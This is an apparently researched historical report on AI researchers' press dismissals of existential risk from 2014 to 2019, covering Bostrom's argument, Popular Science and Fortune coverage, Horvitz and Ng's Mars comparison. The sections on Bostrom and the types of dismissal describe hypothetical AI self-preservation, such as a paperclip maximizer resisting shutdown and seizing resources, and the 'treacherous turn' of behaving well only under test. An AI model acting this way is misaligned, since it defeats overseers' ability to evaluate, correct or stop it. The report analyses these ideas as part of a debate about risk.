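# AI researchers who dismissed existential risk in the press, 2014–2019

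## The warnings of 2014 and the kinds of answer researchers gave

Between 2014 and 2019, several famous people, most of them from outside artificial intelligence research, warned publicly that advanced AI could endanger humanity. Journalists asked AI researchers about the warnings, and many of the best-known answers were dismissive, including those of Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu; Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle; Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot; and Yann LeCun, who headed AI research at Facebook. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who with LeCun developed much of the technique behind modern AI, also doubted the warnings at first but later changed their minds.

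The dispute concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In this report, a warner is anyone who said publicly that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival and that this deserved attention now. A dismissal is a public statement by an AI researcher that this threat is unreal, too distant to work on, or a distraction.

### The warnings, July 2014 to January 2015

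Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made the fullest argument. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked what would happen if machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence. He compared humanity's position in that case to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. The book came out in July in Britain and in September in the United States, according to Chen (2014) in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* Although it is dense and has a great many endnotes, it became a New York Times bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

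Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, also quoted a second message, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the real operating system.)

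Musk went further at an MIT symposium on 24 October, saying, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon, and it never works out. In the same talk, he proposed an international framework to regulate the technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quotes Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat".

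Stephen Hawking gave his warning in a BBC interview that aired on 2 December 2014, according to AFP (2014). The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he spoke through, which used a simple form of AI to suggest his next word. He praised such primitive AI as useful, but said that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself faster and faster while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up.

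Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates added his own warning on 28 January 2015, when a user in a Reddit question-and-answer session asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered the session the same day, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* has his full answer. Gates expected machines first to take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he said, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". By then Musk had pledged $10 million for research on AI's possible dangers, and researchers had begun signing an open letter on keeping AI beneficial.

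### Bostrom's argument

The book offers an explanation of how a computer program might come to kill people, which the comparisons to demons and nuclear weapons do not. Most of the later disputes are about some part of that explanation.

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do most intellectual work about as well as a typical person. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) cites Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

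1. People may one day build human-level AI. Nobody knows when.
2. Superintelligence may follow soon afterwards, since such a machine could help to design better machines. The first one might gain a lead that nobody could take back.
3. Intelligence does not bring decent goals with it. A very clever system could have almost any final goal, including a pointless one.
4. Almost any final goal gives a system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources.
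5. Humans live on those resources and might also interfere. Unless its makers have solved the problem of control beforehand, a plausible default outcome is therefore extinction, with no second attempt.

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and called the first machine capable of it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Bostrom expressed the speed of this process as a ratio, which Brundage (2015) sets out in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. While a human team of fixed size does the work, effort is constant, so progress is steady as long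 as the difficulty does not change. Once the system itself does most of the work, effort rises with its intelligence. Intelligence then doubles at equal intervals if the difficulty still does not change, but growth is only steady if the difficulty rises as fast as intelligence does.

So much depends on how that difficulty behaves, and nobody in 2014 had measured it well. Brundage reports two related doubts. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence was a name for many separate mental skills, with no single place to improve it, so one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster.

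The claim about resources and self-protection rests on what are now called instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help with almost any final goal. Bostrom's favourite example is a paperclip factory run by a superintelligent system whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Nobody has given the system a wish to live, but switching it off would mean fewer paperclips, so staying switched on becomes an instrumental goal. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, adds that it might also want the atoms in human bodies as raw material. The machine doesn't need to be malicious, conscious or fond of power. LeCun later attacked the whole argument on the question of whether real machines would reason like this.

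None of the five steps requires superintelligence to be close. Bostrom writes in the book's preface that he is not arguing that "we are on the threshold of a big breakthrough"; he thought superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive this century. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017) maps the argument premise by premise and likewise assumes only that superintelligence within the century is "a serious possibility". Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that works on this risk, made the same point in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted work to begin because they thought the research and international coordination would take several decades,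 as with climate change.

Bostrom claimed less certainty than the headlines suggested. In the preface he warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and in the chapter on doom he admits to loose ends. Muehlhauser also allowed that the technical problem might look less daunting after more research, or that the world might deal with it in time, as it did with the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

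### What AI could do, and why researchers distrusted large claims

The AI of 2014 gave little sign of any of this. Nearly every system was narrow AI, good for one kind of task such as recognising speech or playing chess. Bostrom reported that programs beat the best humans at draughts, backgammon, chess and Scrabble. Phones answered simple spoken questions, border posts in Europe and Australia matched faces to passports, and machine translation was rough but usable. Programs played Go, a board game with far more possible positions than chess, like a very strong amateur, and Bostrom guessed that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Programs still lacked common sense and a real understanding of language. Robots had trouble even recognising objects and moving around an ordinary room.

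Deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, was already changing AI research. Burden dates the change to 2012, when hardware had become good enough to scale up a decades-old idea. Image recognition improved sharply, and one system learned to play most of a set of Atari video games about as well as a person. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Less than two years earlier, Bostrom's book had allowed a decade for a program to reach that level. Still, AlphaGo could not play chess or follow a conversation. Researchers at the time could reasonably see this record as astonishing progress or as a series of separate tricks that brought general intelligence no closer.

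Experts in the 1950s supposed that a machine able to play chess well would have reached the core of human intellect, but a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough. Sceptics could conclude that an impressive result in one domain proves little about the next. Bostrom concluded instead that other abilities, perhaps including general reasoning, might also be achievable with some surprisingly simple method that nobody had yet found.

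The field also had a painful history with grand predictions. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI research, thought that ten scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as machine use of language in a single summer. Early programs worked on small problems but failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew so quickly. Bostrom gives the example of a program that looks for a proof by trying every combination of five axioms. A five-line proof has 3,125 possible combinations, and a fifty-line proof has about 9 × 10³⁴, more than any computer could ever work through.

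By the mid-1970s funders had lost patience, and the first "AI winter" began, a period of shrinking budgets and widespread scepticism about AI. In Britain, a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end its support for AI research at most universities. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, and for a large Japanese programme to build computers for AI. The expert systems proved expensive to maintain, and the Japanese programme missed its targets. A second winter followed, during which even academics avoided the words "artificial intelligence". Two veterans of the first winter had predicted the second at the field's annual meeting in 1984. They said that pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, that funders would then make cuts, and that serious research would then stop.

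People who had built careers in that climate learned to promise little. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's older figures, complained that worry about "respectability" had driven colleagues towards modest tools and away from human-level intelligence. To such colleagues, talk of superintelligence probably sounded like the kind of claim that had hurt them before, with a prediction of catastrophe added. This helps explain the tone of many dismissals, but it does not show that they were mistaken, since a field that has suffered from hype may be right about the next round of it. The old failures show that the pioneers misjudged how hard human-level AI was, not that it is impossible or even distant.

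### Six kinds of dismissal

The book opposed what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", the view that people can safely ignore the prospect of superintelligence for the time being. Researchers defended this view in about six ways, often using several in one interview.

| Dismissal | What the speaker maintains | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Too far off | Human-level AI is many decades or centuries away | Only the urgency |
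| No path | Present methods do not lead to general intelligence | Only the urgency, unless the speaker means that no method ever will |
| No wish to dominate | Machines will not seek power or resist people unless someone builds that in | The risk itself |
| Nothing to be done yet | Nobody can make a machine safe before knowing its design | Only the urgency |
| Distraction | The talk draws attention from real harms, or damages the field | Neither; it is about the cost of the discussion |
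| Experts do not believe it | The people who build AI are not worried | Depends on why they are not worried |

Saying that such machines are far off does not by itself answer the warnings, because making them safe could also take decades. If the safety research takes thirty years, a confident forecast of at least fifty years is a reason to wait, but a forecast of "probably fifty, perhaps twenty" is not, and few people in 2014 had grounds for anything firmer. Brundage complained in 2015 that many opinion pieces tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing what current AI could not do, and so missed the point about lead time. The "no path" reply is also weak on its own, at least in its modest form that nobody yet knew how to build general intelligence, since Bostrom agreed that no blueprint existed.

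The BBC balanced Hawking with Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, but Carpenter's view of the risk was closer to Hawking's than his place in the article suggests. He saw no urgent danger, believing that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", and he was betting on a good outcome. Yet he also expected full AI within the next few decades, and said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than humans would help them, ignore them or destroy them.

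The claim that machines will have no wish to dominate is more ambitious. If it is true, the date of superintelligence hardly matters, because even a vastly capable machine would be harmless in this respect. But researchers who make the claim have to answer the paperclip example, in which the machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and showing that a computer would lack human ambition or anger is not enough to do that.

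The claim that no useful research can be done yet is fairly easy to test by attempting some. Muehlhauser's article for the World Economic Forum pointed readers to lists of technical and strategic studies that could begin at once. Bostrom thought researchers had already made some progress, at least by showing that several plausible-looking safety schemes would fail. One such scheme was to watch how an advanced system behaves under test and release it if it behaves well. A system that understood its situation would behave well under test whatever its goals were, and might behave differently only when people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn".

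A speaker can accept everything in Bostrom's book and still call the discussion of AI risk a distraction. Roger McNamee, an investor and not an AI researcher, made an early version of this argument when he told CNBC that worrying about AI was "irrelevant" beside mass surveillance, wasted military spending and unwinnable wars. Researchers made their own version, arguing that frightening predictions would bring on the next AI winter. These arguments are about where attention and money should go, and settling them requires some estimate of how large the neglected risk is, which they do not include.

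The weight of an appeal to expert opinion depends on the experts' reasons and on what they are expert in. Researchers may be calm because they think human-level AI is a century away, which bears on urgency, or because they have found a flaw in the argument about instrumental goals, which bears on the risk itself. Muehlhauser began his article with a survey of leading AI scientists, whose answers supported his case fairly well. He then advised readers not to rely on it too heavily, because building Siri or a self-driving car does not make anyone an expert at long-term forecasting.

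## Popular Science, Eric Horvitz and the claim that real AI researchers were not worried

In early 2015 several writers answered Musk, Hawking and Gates by reporting that the people who build AI were not worried. The quotations were genuine, and most of the researchers did think superintelligence was a long way off. But the articles mostly left out that some of the same researchers had just signed an open letter calling for work on AI safety, and that some said elsewhere that even a small chance of losing control was worth preparing for.

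### The open letter and its coverage

The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that works to reduce existential risks. On 2–4 January 2015 the institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, which Musk attended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. About 70 researchers came. The organisers invited no reporters so that people would speak candidly.

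The institute published the letter on 11 January. By then, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. They included Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, but also Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft; the three founders of DeepMind; and Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A later list of signatories, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), also includes LeCun, Bengio, Hinton and Etzioni. By the time AI Magazine reprinted the letter at the end of the year, nearly 7,000 people had signed it. Many were AAAI Fellows, whom the association honours for long and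 significant contributions.

The letter is mildly worded. The signatories recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they wrote more about benefits, such as ending disease and poverty, than about dangers. A longer companion document listed possible research topics. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) highlighted three of the concerns: weapons that kill indiscriminately, liability for driverless cars, and losing control of AI systems so that they no longer follow human wishes. A researcher could sign because of any one of these, so a signature is weak evidence that someone feared for humanity's survival, though better evidence that they thought safety research could usefully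 begin.

Some reporters made the letter sound much more alarming. Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, a story for the technology site CNET, with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", although he said such a machine was decades away.

Within days, Erik Sofge, who wrote about robots and AI for the magazine Popular Science, attacked this coverage there in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wrote that many journalists "are lying to you" and complained that CNET and the BBC had not quoted anyone who worked on the letter, relying on Musk and Hawking instead.

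Sofge interviewed people behind the letter. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost entirely about superintelligence. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had helped with the letter, told him it was meant to calm the public and draw attention to nearer problems, such as systems that achieve a broadly stated goal in a way nobody anticipated. Selman called an AI takeover "one angle that you could worry about", but said it was not a big worry for him and his colleagues. He thought a few people should study it, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic disaster.

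Selman also had a technical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He said that people often fail to distinguish between what a computer could do in principle, with unlimited resources, and what more resources will actually achieve. In many problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially, which had defeated the early AI programs. If every extra variable doubles the number of combinations to check, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more variable in the same time. A program trying to improve itself might meet the same limit, and its gains would then shrink instead of compounding. Selman said that there were "real computational barriers" to machines becoming great programmers or mathematicians, and that these "may actually be fundamental", but he did not claim to have shown that self-improvement would slow in this way.

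Sofge wrote that researchers who were extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", but gave no count. On 15 January, Musk announced his $10 million for safety research, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would hand out as grants. Sofge then updated his article to admit that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". CNET had exaggerated what the letter said, but Sofge had also been wrong about what its organisers wanted. Selman's own view was less dismissive than the article made it seem. In an interview with FLI, he said of the risk from advanced AI, "I'm quite certain it's not zero, and the impact could be very high".

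### Sofge's four researchers

About two weeks later, after Gates had given his warning on Reddit, Sofge published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) in Popular Science. He had put questions to LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the co-founders of the AI start-up Vicarious. He explained that he had originally contacted them for a print story and had chosen them for their experience in machine learning and deep learning, not for any opinions they had published. He also said he was running their answers with little or no editing.

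This was more open than most journalism on the subject, and deep learning researchers were sensible people to ask how close human-level AI was. But four is a small sample, and two of them ran the same company. The same rule would have included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had written in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that people should prepare for it carefully.

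Sofge noted that "the common thread in these responses is time". One researcher said that superintelligence "isn't something that will be created suddenly or by accident", and another said that AI was still far from the intelligence of a mouse. LeCun thought Musk's comparison with nuclear weapons was exaggerated, but he also thought that people had misinterpreted it. Sofge also noted that Bengio had not ruled out danger in the future.

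Sofge concluded that genuine AI researchers "are not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future". The answers supported "now" fairly well, but "in the future" was mostly his own addition. He also asked how anyone could build a prison for a demon "when demons aren't real", which turns a forecast that superintelligence is far away into a claim that it will never exist.

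Sofge made a similar jump about Vicarious, a company Musk had invested in to keep an eye on AI. Musk had said that the leading AI companies recognised the danger of superintelligence and were taking steps to ensure safety, so Sofge asked Phoenix what Vicarious spent on safeguards against it. He summarised the reply as saying that Vicarious was doing nothing and that the subject was "simply not on their radar". Yet both founders had signed the open letter by 11 January, and AI Magazine later printed it under ten names, including theirs (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015, *Letter to the Editor*). George (2016) wrote that Vicarious had contributed to both the letter and the research document, and that the document covered work that would help "along the path toward human-level AGI". The company may well have had no budget for superintelligence, but its founders had clearly thought about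 the safety of much more advanced AI.

The headline also leaves out LeCun's view that even if an AI uprising is very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He compared this to the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began before genetic engineering was widely used, and he agreed with Bengio that there was plenty of time. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted these remarks that May without giving a source. They probably come from Sofge's interview, since they end by mentioning Bengio, and Sofge introduces Bengio as the person LeCun has just referred to.

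The print story ran in Popular Science's March issue and is online as *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. The title is categorical, but in the text Sofge rejected only an "imminent robot uprising". George told him that AI researchers were "a long way away" from building anything that should worry the public. LeCun, in Sofge's paraphrase, called human-level AI a difficult and perhaps hopeless goal. Bengio said that people in his field worried instead about the fear-mongering, which might confuse the public, drive away students and investors, and even lead "crazy people" who believed the claims to attack AI researchers. Sofge concluded that the field's most urgent task was "the branding challenge, not the technological one". Bengio's fear of violence was reasonable and is a reason to speak carefully about the risk, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

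### Fortune's five voices and Eric Horvitz

Fortune ran a similar article on 5 March, *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), which presented five people who thought the worries were overblown. Two of them were discussing topics other than existential risk. The economist David Autor said that commentators overstate how many jobs machines will take, and the ethicist Deborah Johnson argued that humans remain involved in military drones' decisions.

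Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of Palm Computing and the AI company Numenta, gave the most direct denial: "There won't be an intelligence explosion. There is no existential threat." He limited this claim to the coming decades and said that people could "easily change direction" if a new threat appeared. This assumes that people would notice the threat while they could still act on it, which Bostrom doubted when he described systems that behave well until nobody can stop them.

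Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought there were real near-term concerns, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy or power grids overreacting to fluctuations. But he called "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. This is a fair answer to much of the press coverage, but a weak answer to Bostrom. His paperclip machine has the same goal throughout and gets better at pursuing it, without ever waking up or turning on anyone.

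The fifth voice was Horvitz, whom headline writers found useful because he worked for the company Gates had founded. In an interview published a few days before Gates's Reddit session, Horvitz had said of the possibility of people losing control of some kinds of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The Week's *Bill Gates* (2015) contrasted the two men and said that Horvitz did not believe AI "presented any great risks". Other outlets ran headlines such as "Nothing To Fear From Artificial Intelligence, Says Microsoft's Eric Horvitz".

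But Horvitz had gone on to explain that he was confident because he expected people to be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". His optimism assumed that people would take precautions, so it was not a reason to skip them. He argued for precautions more plainly in a longer interview with NPR, the American public radio network. He doubted that the software of the day could grow into something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to a kite evolving into a 747. But he had "mixed feelings" about whether machines might one day redesign themselves beyond human control, and thought that even a small chance of some of these scenarios made it "worth investing time and effort to be proactive".

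As president of AAAI, Horvitz had also set up a panel in 2008–09 on the long-term future of AI, which he co-chaired with Selman. One of its three groups studied the long-term pace of AI and how to keep control of it. According to the slides in Horvitz (2016), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the panel's members disagreed about superintelligence but saw a need to study how to specify and control what AI systems do. The 2015 open letter cites this panel as one of its motivations.

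### The One Hundred Year Study

In July 2014, the month Bostrom's book came out in Britain, Horvitz set out plans for a permanent version of the panel, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford. Its endowment was meant to last as long as the university. A standing committee appoints a new group of experts every few years to report on AI and its effects on society. Horvitz's founding memo listed 18 topics, including privacy, warfare, the economy and "loss of control of AI systems".

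The first report, written by a panel of 17 led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, appeared in 2016. The panel included Etzioni and Brooks, two of the best-known sceptics. It "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intent of their own or was likely to do so in the near future. The committee had asked the panel to consider the next fifteen years in a typical North American city, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could have agreed with both statements.

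*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* also states that a race of superhuman robots like those in films is not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Russell objected to the word "possible" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Sceptics had usually said that superhuman AI was far away, and he could not recall serious AI researchers ever publicly calling it impossible. He compared the statement to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. The sentence may refer only to robots like those in films, and it does include the word "probably". But if it refers to superhuman AI in general, it is a much larger claim than the report's fifteen-year forecast, which does not support it.

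Littman chaired the panel that wrote the next report, in 2021. Most of the dangers it discussed were already present, including disinformation and discrimination by automated systems. But it warned that losing meaningful control of AI would become a more serious concern as the systems grew more capable and society came to depend on them. This warning was closer to Horvitz's original list of topics than to the first report's assurance about robots.

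### Scott Alexander's counter-list

By May 2015, articles were reusing the same few quotations. Ramez Naam, who had once managed AI researchers at Microsoft, collected several of them in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He first pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, then quoted four people who were: Etzioni, Littman, LeCun and Ng. Littman's words came from Fortune and LeCun's from Sofge. The site The Libertarian Republic then ran Naam's piece, and Littman's own department at Brown reported that he had been quoted there (Polhemus, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, 2015). A reader who saw all of these articles might have thought the number of sceptics was growing, although the articles were quoting the same people.

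Naam's quotations also made a weak argument. In the extract he chose, LeCun says only that most people who worry about a superintelligent AI removing its own safeguards "are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". Ng discusses whether computers will become conscious, which Bostrom's argument does not require. Naam added that nobody would want to buy a self-driving car with opinions of its own. This is probably true, but a car without opinions could still be dangerous if it pursued the goal its makers gave it in a way they had not foreseen.

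Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied the same month with Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He accused Naam and the others of quoting the same "cherry-picked" researchers without checking for other opinions, and made a list of his own. To be on it, a person had to work in AI and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry. They also had to have made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity is a popular name for the moment when machines begin to improve themselves beyond human understanding.)

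He named ten living researchers, as well as Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Several had spoken very directly about danger:

- Russell wrote that capable machines with the wrong values could cause "perhaps even species-ending problems". To those who saw no risk for centuries, he pointed out that less than a day passed between the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissing atomic energy and Leo Szilard thinking of the nuclear chain reaction.
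- David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". He thought early general AI would be safe, and that researchers could use it to test ways of keeping later systems friendly.
- Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that.
- Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), said that advanced AIs "will not be under our control" and that making them slaves would turn them into adversaries.

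The others were Hans Moravec, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Andrew Davison. A few such names were enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher was worried. But because Alexander's rule used "and/or", the list also included people who expected superintelligence without much fearing it. Moravec looked forward to intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Davison wrote mainly that progress was startlingly fast, although he placed himself outside "the super-optimistic camp".

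The list also could not show how common the worry was, because Alexander had chosen people for their opinions. Grace (2017) argued in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that such collections can show that concern is no longer a fringe view, but that judging how common it is also requires knowing how many researchers there are altogether. Sofge's four interviews have the same problem. Alexander also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, but he warned that people who took the idea seriously might have been more likely to reply. He later wrote on Slate Star Codex that the survey had drawn too heavily on futurist conferences.

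Alexander wrote that the real disagreement between sceptics and believers was about "when we should start preparing" for human-level AI, not when it would arrive. In his account, both camps opposed panic and bans on research and thought that a few bright people should begin work on the problem, so he did not think the two lists showed a deeply divided field. Krakovna recommended his article to the institute's readers two days after he published it.

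This describes some of the sceptics very well. Horvitz wanted early work on low-probability dangers, Selman wanted a few people to study superintelligence, and LeCun wanted precautions and ethics panels. It fits Hawkins less well, because he saw no existential threat in the coming decades and called for no early work, saying only that people could change direction if a threat appeared. Alexander was right that believers as a group did not expect human-level AI especially soon. Bostrom and Muehlhauser, for example, made cautious forecasts. But individuals' views differed widely. Legg forecast it in about ten years, while LeCun called the singularity "so far out that we can write science fiction about it".

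Alexander also made the believers sound more modest than some of them were. Russell wanted more than a couple of people to make a start. He expected control and safety to become central to AI as the field matured, just as containing the reaction is central to nuclear fusion research.

The summary fits Etzioni and Littman worst. Etzioni called the "dystopian vision" wrong because it confuses intelligence with autonomy. He said a computer would not have goals and a will of its own just because it was smart. Alexander noticed this, and near the end of his essay he complained that anyone who had read Bostrom would know that a machine's goals are "exactly the problem". But here the two men disagreed about whether the danger exists at all. If Etzioni was right, there was very little to prepare for, whether people started in 2015 or fifty years later.

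## Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, another researcher Naam quoted, compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the earliest known version, from February 2015, he made the fairly modest point that he did not know how to do useful work on the problem. Within a year he had shortened this to a one-line comparison that makes the worry itself sound silly, and later writers mostly repeated the short form.

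### The Fusion interview

Ng was a leading expert on the AI of the day. He had taught the subject at Stanford, co-founded the online education company Coursera and helped create Google Brain, a project whose software taught itself to recognise cats in YouTube videos in 2012. He joined Baidu in May 2014 and ran its laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, which worked on speech recognition, image search and advertising. Because his job was to get AI into products, he also had an interest in its reputation.

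Ng was already answering questions about killer robots before he made the Mars comparison. Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, asked him whether AI was a potential threat. Ng replied that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. He thought the real problem was AI's effect on work, since self-driving vehicles might affect the jobs of 3.5 million American truck drivers, and he called the hype about killer robots "an unnecessary distraction" from that problem.

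Ng discussed Mars later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion, now online at Splinter as *The case against killer robots*. It was published by 27 February, when Siegel (2015) shared it under the same title with readers of the robotics site Robohub. Asked about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, Ng said he saw no realistic path "from the stuff we work on today" to software that turns evil, and that most of the people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentience or consciousness.

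The reporter then asked Ng whether another forty years of progress in AI and computer hardware would produce sentient AI. Ng answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He cited machine translation as evidence. The best systems had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in a very different way.

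The reporter added, "Notice that he didn't actually answer the question." The complaint was fair. Ng had explained why the methods of 2015 were not enough, but forty years is a long time to find new ones, and he didn't say whether he thought anyone would.

Ng said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Centuries from now, when people had settled Mars, overpopulation might be a pressing problem. People might be dying of pollution, and somebody might ask how he could fail to care, but he said it was not productive to work on the problem now. Some AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but this was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that".

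So Ng accepted that the danger might one day be real and deadly. His claim was about what he could usefully do in 2015.

### How the wording changed

In March 2015 Ng gave a keynote on deep learning at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia. The talk was meant to separate hype from reality, according to the abstract published by insideHPC (2015), which included a complaint that people had linked deep learning to everything from world peace to "evil killer robots". Garling interviewed him again that spring, and the conversation is online as Ciencia en Canoa's *Andrew Ng* (2015).

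The short form of the comparison appeared in February 2016, in Ng's answer to a question on Quora. HuffPost republished the answer under his name as *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. Higginbotham (2016) reported in Fortune, in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, that Ng used the comparison on stage in San Francisco a month later, the day after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol. Lynch (2017) reported that he used it again at Stanford's business school.

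| Date | Source | The comparison | What Ng added |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Splinter | He does not work on "preventing AI from turning evil", just as he does not work on Martian overpopulation | It may happen in hundreds or thousands of years; he does not know how to work on it productively |
| Spring 2015 | Ciencia en Canoa | He does not worry about AI turning evil, for the same reason | "how can we productively worry about this problem now?" |
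| February 2016 | Ng, on Quora | Anyone who worries about "AI evil superintelligence" now might as well worry about Martian overpopulation | He sees no realistic path to AI threatening humanity |
| March 2016 | Higginbotham | "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" | Robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about; others may set up committees |
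| March 2017 | Lynch | Fear of "evil AI killer robots today is a little bit like" fear of Martian overpopulation | There is no clear path to sentient AI; it might take hundreds or thousands of years |

In 2015 Ng was talking about his own work, but by 2016 he was talking about whether anyone should worry. These are different claims, since people can reasonably worry about a problem they do not yet know how to solve, and may pay someone to find out whether it can be solved. Without the earlier sentence about productive work, the only reason for waiting left in the comparison was that the danger was a long way off.

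Ng wrote the Quora answer himself, so journalists were not to blame for this. He also dropped a second qualification there. He had told Fusion that he saw no realistic path from the AI of the day to evil software, but on Quora he wrote that he saw no realistic path "to AI threatening humanity", without limiting the claim to existing AI. Yet in the next paragraph he wrote that everyone in his field hoped for a technological breakthrough and that nobody could predict when one would come. If so, he could hardly know that a breakthrough would not open such a path.

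Ng was still fairly relaxed about other people studying the question. Higginbotham quotes him as saying, "I don't object to people starting committees to study this ..."

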